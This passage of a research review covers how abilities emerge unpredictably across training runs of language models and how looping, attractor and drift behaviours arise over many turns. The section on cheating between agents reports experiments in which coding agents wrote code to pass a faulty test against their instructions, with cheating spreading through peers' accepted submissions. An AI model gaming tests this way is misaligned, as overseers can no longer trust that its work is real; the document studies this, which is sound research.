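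Some real thresholds remained. Highly successful runs appeared quite suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. In a second task, which was to count upwards from one number to another, one-layer models never managed sequences much longer than those in training, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues call such a threshold the minimum capacity for a task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so an ability usually appears in models larger than it needs.

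The counting task may also explain why scores fall before they rise on the tasks Wei pointed to. As the networks got wider, average accuracy dropped and then recovered because the share of successful runs dipped, while the successful runs themselves kept improving.

### Two groups under a continuous measure

Requiring every digit of a 40-digit sum to be right is an extreme case of exact-match scoring, which might itself have produced the two groups. Zhao and colleagues instead measured the loss on the worst digit of each answer, which varies continuously, and the runs still formed two groups. They calculated each digit's loss with the correct earlier digits as input, so the split also does not depend on feeding models' mistakes back to them. They chose this strict measure, which ignores every other digit, because errors were rare and averaging over the whole answer would have hidden them.

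The partly retrained Qwen2.5 models are a more realistic test. The researchers ran 80 seeds for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions. (An appendix gives 20 for some of the results with 1.5 billion parameters.) The half-billion-parameter model went through the same stages as the addition models, with more MMLU questions in place of more parameters:

| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | What the runs did on MMLU |
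|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored close to 0% |
| 10% | One group scored close to 0%, the other 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All scored around 25% or better |

At 10%, a statistical test confirmed that the loss on MMLU was also split (*p* < 0.001). In some cases, clusters appeared in the loss but not in the accuracy. The distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so the 80 models would have looked nearly identical to a developer who tracked only that loss.

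The runs differed mostly in whether they had relearned to give a valid option, and much less in what they knew about the subjects. Most of each network also kept its original training. The experiment shows that luck can decide whether a real language model acquires a format, but it can't show how much luck affected the original training of Qwen2.5.

In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first rule, which is correct in English, gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the second gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most three-layer models got around 70% of such sentences right, so they followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent,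 with most getting 100% and some getting 0%.

### How much ordinary models vary

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, give reason not to read too much into these splits. They retrained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. On standard multiple-choice tests, models of the same size got very similar average scores. Of all the runs, only two stood out, both with 410 million parameters, and both had suffered sudden spikes in loss during training.

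Individual answers varied more. On two science tests, models with different seeds had an agreement of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. So two models can get the same score while disagreeing about many of the questions. Averaging over hundreds of questions will hide most of this variation, unless the questions all depend on one skill, such as handling the multiple-choice format.

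### Copying attention from a later model

With ten seeds of each Pythia size (the original and nine new ones), researchers could study when an ability appears as well as whether it does. Baherwani and colleagues did this with their single-token prompts in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026). In one prompt, the model saw a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply that number. In another, a sentence mentioned John and Mary and said that John was giving something away, and the model had to name Mary as the recipient. They counted an ability as present once the correct token became the model's first choice.

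Some of the smallest models never learned to repeat the numbers. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do it, but at widely different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average. In one of the 410-million-parameter models, the probability of the right number jumped from near zero to about 0.6, according to the companion post *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026).

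The saved copies are usually 1,000 training steps apart, which is about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the training run. Copies saved closer together might show a steep slope instead of a jump. Ten seeds is also a small sample. If one small model in ten could learn a task, all ten would still fail 35% of the time.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns from the copy just after the jump into the copy just before it. A head's output is *SV*, where *V* is the information available at each position and *S* is the head's table of attention weights. They proceeded as follows:

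1. Run the prompt through the later copy and save each head's table, *S*′.
2. Run the same prompt through the earlier copy, but make one head use *S*′ instead of its own *S*. Its output becomes *S*′*V*, with *V* still computed by the earlier copy.
3. Note how much the probability of the correct token rises, then repeat this for every head.
4. Discard heads whose main change was to look more at the first token, a common habit that has little to do with the task.
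5. Take the heads that made the most difference, up to 16, and transplant all their tables together.

This brought out the ability in the earlier copy and recovered most of the gain. For the number string, the two most important heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the matching place in the first string, much like the pair Olsson and colleagues described.

The earlier copy could therefore already do everything the task required except find the right tokens. Finding them is most of the difficulty in a copying task, but may be a much smaller part of it in a task like a word problem. The researchers also picked heads that helped on that same prompt. The result does not mean that an ordinary request could have got the answer from the earlier copy.

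The jump also came at different times for different prompts on the same task, even in a single model, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the probability on any one of them. In seven of the 410-million-parameter models, the heads that mattered for different copying prompts still overlapped nearly five times as much as chance would predict.

### Why attention is learned suddenly

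Baherwani and colleagues think that a model has to search for the right attention pattern and gets little benefit from being nearly right. They tested this on strings of bits where each output depended on a fixed selection of the inputs. There are 560 ways to choose 3 inputs out of 16, and 12,870 ways to choose 8. With 3 inputs, small transformers learned the task in a series of sudden improvements as they found the selection for one output after another. With 8, they made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention weights towards the right inputs, the models learned the task in under 1,000 steps without a plateau.

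This would explain why larger models learn earlier, because each additional head is another chance to find the pattern. In these experiments, many small heads generally worked better than a few big ones, as long as each head was large enough for the task. More layers did not help with the bit strings, and eight layers did worse than one, so the benefit of size depends on which part of the model grows.

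Two theoretical papers support the link between attention and sudden learning. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) finds a plateau before any improvement on a simple problem where the model must pick one relevant token out of many. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares two kinds of attention on a copying problem. With softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use, the loss dropped discontinuously once there was enough training data, whereas with simpler linear attention the change set in continuously. Some of the suddenness may therefore come from the transformer's design rather than from the skill being learned.

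Models can also lose abilities during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that a 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a 410-million-parameter model reached 28% on a difficult task after 100,000 steps but later fell to 4%, so a test of only the finished model would have missed most of that ability.

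### Phases that all models share

Single skills arrive at unpredictable times, but the broad course of training is very regular. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers as well as Mamba and RWKV, two designs that do not use ordinary attention. The study compared the probability each model gave to words in natural sentences with three simple predictors: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close its meaning is to that of the rest of the sentence.

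In the first phase, models learn to favour common words. In the second, they rely less on how common a word is and more on the words just before it. In the third, the balance between the two settles. The phases came in the same order in every model, though their timing differed. At their peak, the three predictors accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities, and they still accounted for at least half of it afterwards, even in the largest models.

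Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these phases depend more on the task of predicting text than on the design of the network. Their Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the agreement between designs covers only early training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) likewise sums up earlier work as showing that models acquire skills along broadly similar paths whatever the random seed or model family. This is compatible with the Pythia results, because an average over 100,000 words can change in a regular way even if the model learns each pattern at a random moment.

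### What a threshold in model size means

The 2022 tables listed the smallest model that had an ability, and each entry came from a single training run. If the addition experiments are a guide, such a threshold depends on the capacity the task needs, the probability that a model of that size learns it, and chance in that particular run. A larger model is more likely to learn the task and usually starts learning it earlier in training, but a smaller model that fails may still have enough capacity.

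Chance probably doesn't explain everything in those tables. Du and colleagues' three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, all began to improve on MMLU at about the same loss, which would be unlikely if the timing were as random as it was for repeating numbers. Chance may matter most for narrow skills and for models with barely enough parameters or data to learn them. Nobody has trained a model the size of GPT-3 enough times to find out.

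The scoring objection of 2023 also needs correcting, because all-or-nothing marking did not create Zhao and colleagues' two groups or the leaps in the Pythia models. Both appear in continuous measures too. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that progress is often smooth on average, but an average of 40% can mean that every model gets 40% of the answers right, or that four models in ten get them all right and the rest get none. Developers can distinguish these cases only by repeating the training run, which is expensive. A developer would have to train a small model 22 times to have a 90% chance of seeing an ability that emerges in one run in ten.

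## Behaviours that appear only over many turns, 2019 to 2026

Most experiments on attention heads and repeated training runs scored models on text that people had written. Some behaviours appear only when a model runs for a long time on its own text, such as a sentence that repeats endlessly or a conversation that keeps arriving at the same subject. Janus had watched long runs of this kind in Loom, but chose which branch to follow at each fork. Other researchers let models run unattended and counted what they produced.

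### Repetition loops in GPT-2

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 continue 5,000 openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| How the program chose each token | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|
| Always the most probable (greedy decoding) | 73.66% |
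| Searching for a probable continuation, with 16 candidates kept at a time | 28.94% |
| At random from the 40 most probable, at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| At random from the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% of the probability | 0.36% |
| At random from all tokens | 0.22% |
| (Human text) | 0.28% |

Every row used the same weights, so whether GPT-2 got stuck in a loop depended heavily on the program that chose each token. Drawing from all tokens prevented loops but produced gibberish. The fourth method, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, came close to human text on both counts.

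Researchers have found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated, even if its words are random. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of over 90% of its tokens, and further copies raised it more until it levelled off. Such repetition was rare in the training text, where only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

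Sentences that were probable to begin with gained probability fastest. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it does worst in the table. It also never leaves a loop once the chance of another repeat has climbed to 99%, whereas random sampling leaves after about 100 repeats on average.

Xu and colleagues put the repeated sentences in the input themselves, so they measured the model's tendency to repeat without feeding its output back in. Feedback turns this tendency into a loop, because the model then produces the first repeat and every later one.

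An induction head would produce this effect, since it looks up what followed the same words last time. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attribute repetition to the training data instead. They found that models trained on more repetitive text repeat themselves more, and that hiding repeated words from the model's attention during training greatly reduced the problem. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites evidence linking the two explanations, including a finding that the amount of repetition in the training text determines whether induction heads form. Repetitive training data may therefore cause models to repeat themselves by leading them to form induction heads.

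### Larger models loop less

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models for lists longer than the number of true answers, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. Small Pythia models filled the list by repeating answers. Larger ones gave more correct answers, but also more invented ones. When the question was about a person who doesn't exist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. A 6.9-billion-parameter model made the same shift from repetition to invention during training.

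Scale delayed repetition but did not eliminate it. Within a single long answer, even the best models went through the stages in reverse order, from correct answers to invented ones, then to rephrasing earlier items, and finally to exact repetition.

Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write far more text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. With greedy decoding, another 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones.

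Pipis and colleagues reproduced one cause of looping in a small puzzle. At a junction with five branches, the right branch is taken 70% of the time in the training text, and the other 30% of the time the path goes back to the start. A model that can't tell which branch is right spreads the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%. Going back is then the most probable move, so with greedy decoding the model goes back every time it reaches the junction. In a real solution, the equivalent of going back is restating a known fact. Greater ability helps because the model can recognise the right step, but Pipis and colleagues suspect that some problems will be hard enough to make a model of any size loop.

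*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that open models with 26 and 31 billion parameters still fell into loops. A common remedy is to penalise tokens the model has already used, but a strong penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

### Paraphrases that come back every second round

Models can also fall into a loop across successive answers. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence and then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds, showing them only the latest version each time. The wording soon began to alternate between two versions instead of drifting further from the original. When paraphrasing a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in its seventh version, "acts as a protection" in its eighth,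 and "serves as a safeguard" again in its ninth.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version *T*ᵢ with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂)

Here *d* is the edit distance, scaled between 0 and 1. A perfect two-step cycle gives τ = 1, but so does a text that has stopped changing. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared every round with every other, and found that odd rounds resembled one another, as did even rounds.

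Model size had no consistent effect. Llama 3 scored 0.72 with 8 billion parameters and 0.60 with 70 billion, while Qwen2.5 cycled strongly even with 72 billion.

The instructions explain much of the two-step cycle. A paraphrase has to keep the meaning and change the words, so if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. When Wang and colleagues showed the model its last two versions and asked for something different from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. Two-step cycles also appeared when the task was translating a text back and forth or polishing it.

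The cycle persisted at higher temperatures and when four different models were used in rotation. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round barely weakened it, lowering τ from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. The main experiments made cycles more likely because the program always passed on the most probable of ten candidates. Any fixed rule for choosing among a finite number of texts must eventually repeat itself, but not necessarily within a few rounds or in a cycle of only two texts.

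### Claude in conversation with itself

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and let them talk without a task. The copies discussed consciousness, then thanked each other at length, and finally exchanged spiritual phrases, emoji and near-silence. Ko and Geiping (2026) report in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that over 90% of the conversations followed this progression. In Bowman and Fish's interview *Claude Finds God* (2025), the interviewer reads the two Anthropic researchers a line from a conversation between two Claudes: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn".

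Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* quotes Anthropic calling this "spiritual bliss" a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" that it had not intentionally trained. It also quotes an account of a variation in which the copies could end the conversation, which they did after about seven turns. By then they had already reached the themes of consciousness and gratitude, but usually not the emoji and the silence. The last stage therefore appears only if something keeps the conversation going.

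In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander proposed an explanation: Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, which made it "kind of a hippie". In Ko and Geiping's summary of the idea, each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as effusive as the start of the conversation, although nobody would notice the increase from one reply to the next. The explanation fits the order of the stages, but testing it would require measuring how much each reply adds.

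Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of the results, gives the most common topic for several of them:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
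| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |

The most common subject changed between versions from one company, which points to differences in training. The 35% for Opus 4 is also far below the earlier figure of over 90%, but the two measure different things. One counts main topics and the other a sequence of stages, and the opening instructions varied in 2026. Still, the pattern may depend more on the opening instructions than the first reports suggested.

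### Drift or attractor

Conversations that end in similar places have not necessarily settled there. They may just move a little in the same direction at every turn. Starting them from different places helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose two conversations begin 10 points apart on some scale:

| What happens at each turn | Gap after 30 turns |
|---|---|
| Both scores rise by 1 (drift) | 10 |
| Both scores move a tenth of the way to the same fixed value (attractor) | 0.4 |
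| Both scores rise by 10% (amplification) | 174 |

Amplification alone makes conversations diverge, so Alexander's explanation also needs something that limits it. Language may do this, since a reply made only of emoji can hardly become more effusive.

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model arguing for and the other against. Some debates paired a model with itself, and others paired different models. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When models debated themselves, the replies started out similar and moved towards a different region for each model.

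Their main measure of how separate the regions are uses too low a threshold. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both models, so two models with the same distribution of replies would score 2. Four of the eight models in the comparison score less than that.

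The repeated runs are better evidence. Conversations with different random seeds ended in similar regions, and the models remained distinct from one another when Ko and Geiping removed the for-and-against roles. Another model, acting as judge, also found recognisable habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, which agrees with Anthropic's result for the same model.

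In mixed debates, some models moved towards their partners more than others. On a scale from 0, where a model ends where it would have ended alone, to 1, where it ends where its partner would have, Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67, though the second figure comes from a single pairing, with GPT-4o mini. The measure uses a model's solo ending both as the starting point and to set the direction of its partner, so chance variation in that ending can look like movement towards the partner. The judge's scores support the result for Haiku more directly, because its partners began to comment on the conversation more than they did when debating themselves.

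Amplification was not general. In conversations without assigned sides, the models' opinions settled at different levels and did not grow steadily more extreme.

### How much text moves a loop

Inserting text into a settled loop tests how firmly it has settled. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps, inserted a passage at one step, and sorted the final texts into clusters. An insertion of about 40 tokens, or two sentences, was enough to make half the runs end in a different cluster from matching runs without it.

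Even with nothing inserted, two runs ended in different clusters 35% of the time because of random sampling alone. Longer insertions raised this rate to at most 67%, so they accounted for no more than 32 percentage points. The 35% rate also means that one starting text could lead to several endings, so these patterns are much looser than the paraphrase cycles.

Kaplanski used a stricter test for lasting changes. The run had to leave its cluster when the text arrived and still be outside it at the end. The result depended on how much of the past the program kept:

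| Text inserted | Memory | Runs that left their cluster and stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | Last 12,000 characters | about 36% |
| 400 tokens | Everything | about 50% |
| 1,500 tokens | Everything | 75–80% |

With the shorter memory, the program had usually deleted the inserted passage before the run ended. In a third kind of loop, each output replaced the whole input, and nearly any insertion changed the result, mostly because the inserted text became the next input. When the program included the passage in the model's input once but did not store it, only 12–32% of runs changed. The stability of a loop therefore depends partly on the program that runs it.

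### Feeding back an average instead of a token

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop that is not ordinary text generation. A network represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Ordinarily the program picks one token and feeds its embedding back. Jones feeds back the average of all the embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

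*x*ₙ₊₁ = Σₜ *p*(*t* | *x*ₙ) × *e*ₜ

where *e*ₜ is the embedding of token *t*. If the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times one embedding plus 0.4 times the other, which corresponds to no word at all. The average also replaces the previous one, so the input is always a fixed prompt plus one item and never grows. A few experimental reasoning methods, such as Soft Thinking, feed back similar averages.

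Jones varied the temperature and a steering vector added inside the network. At some settings the loop settled into a cycle, whose most probable tokens read "is it is it" or repeated "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph. At others it was chaotic, meaning that it never settled and that tiny differences grew exponentially. Pairs of chaotic runs that began with a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ wrote the same text for between 10 and 151 steps before diverging, in the examples Jones gives. In the smallest model, changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters only the rounding, changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

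Both kinds of behaviour occurred in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and size did not reliably reduce chaos. Without steering, Qwen2.5-14B was chaotic at 9 to 17 of 48 temperatures, depending on the prompt, and Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at 0 to 7. With steering, Llama 3.3 70B was chaotic at about a fifth of the settings in one scan, and Qwen2.5-72B was chaotic at only six confirmed settings out of 1,024.

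These results don't show that chatbot conversations are chaotic in the same sense. In ordinary generation, a difference in the tenth decimal place disappears unless it changes which token the program picks, and the context keeps growing. Jones also tested ordinary sampled answers to multiplication problems and found lower accuracy on prompts whose averaged loop was chaotic, but the gap vanished once Jones adjusted for difficulty.

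### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's output can also return to it through other copies of the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

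Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the round before. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the others cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents warned that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

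Vaid's controlled experiments prove that the cheats caused more cheating. The comparison between neighbours does not prove this by itself, because agents near the planted cheater might have differed in what else they saw. In the experiments, 94% of agents cheated when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Group size mattered little. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and two of 159 did in teams of 256.

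Part of the effect occurs without other agents. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68, even though they had no cheat to copy. Showing agents a working cheat without naming its source raised the number from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. A teammate's accepted cheat both shows agents how to cheat and suggests that cheating is allowed.

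The weights never changed, so the cheating could spread only through the text. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and were still in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The spread also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

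### How much one turn can predict

Researchers can measure both repetition and cheating in a single step by writing the earlier text themselves. A repeated sentence or a planted example of cheating puts the model in a situation it would otherwise reach only after running for a while. A test with no earlier text will miss most of the tendency, as shown by the 7% cheating rate among lone agents.

In Jones's loop, the response to one step sometimes reveals where the loop will end. Near a setting where a two-step cycle disappears, the loop behaves for a while as if the cycle were still there. Jones used the model's derivatives to calculate how long this would last at several such points, and was right to within one trip round the cycle in 42 of 48 cases. A simple equation with two coefficients was enough to describe this behaviour in a network of half a billion parameters, which is emergence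 in the complexity-science sense.

Nobody has yet done this for conversations. Ko and Geiping base their predictions for mixed debates on how each model behaves in conversation with itself, which they can learn only by running 20 turns first. Much of the movement in the mixed debates also went in directions not predicted by where each model ended up on its own.

The paraphrase cycles are clearly more than accumulated drift, because a thousand different sentences fell into the same alternation and returned to it after small changes. The evidence also favours attractors in conversations, but 20 or 30 turns may be too few to distinguish a settled state from slow drift. Running the same conversations for several hundred turns would help distinguish them, because drifting conversations would keep moving while those in an attractor would stay there.
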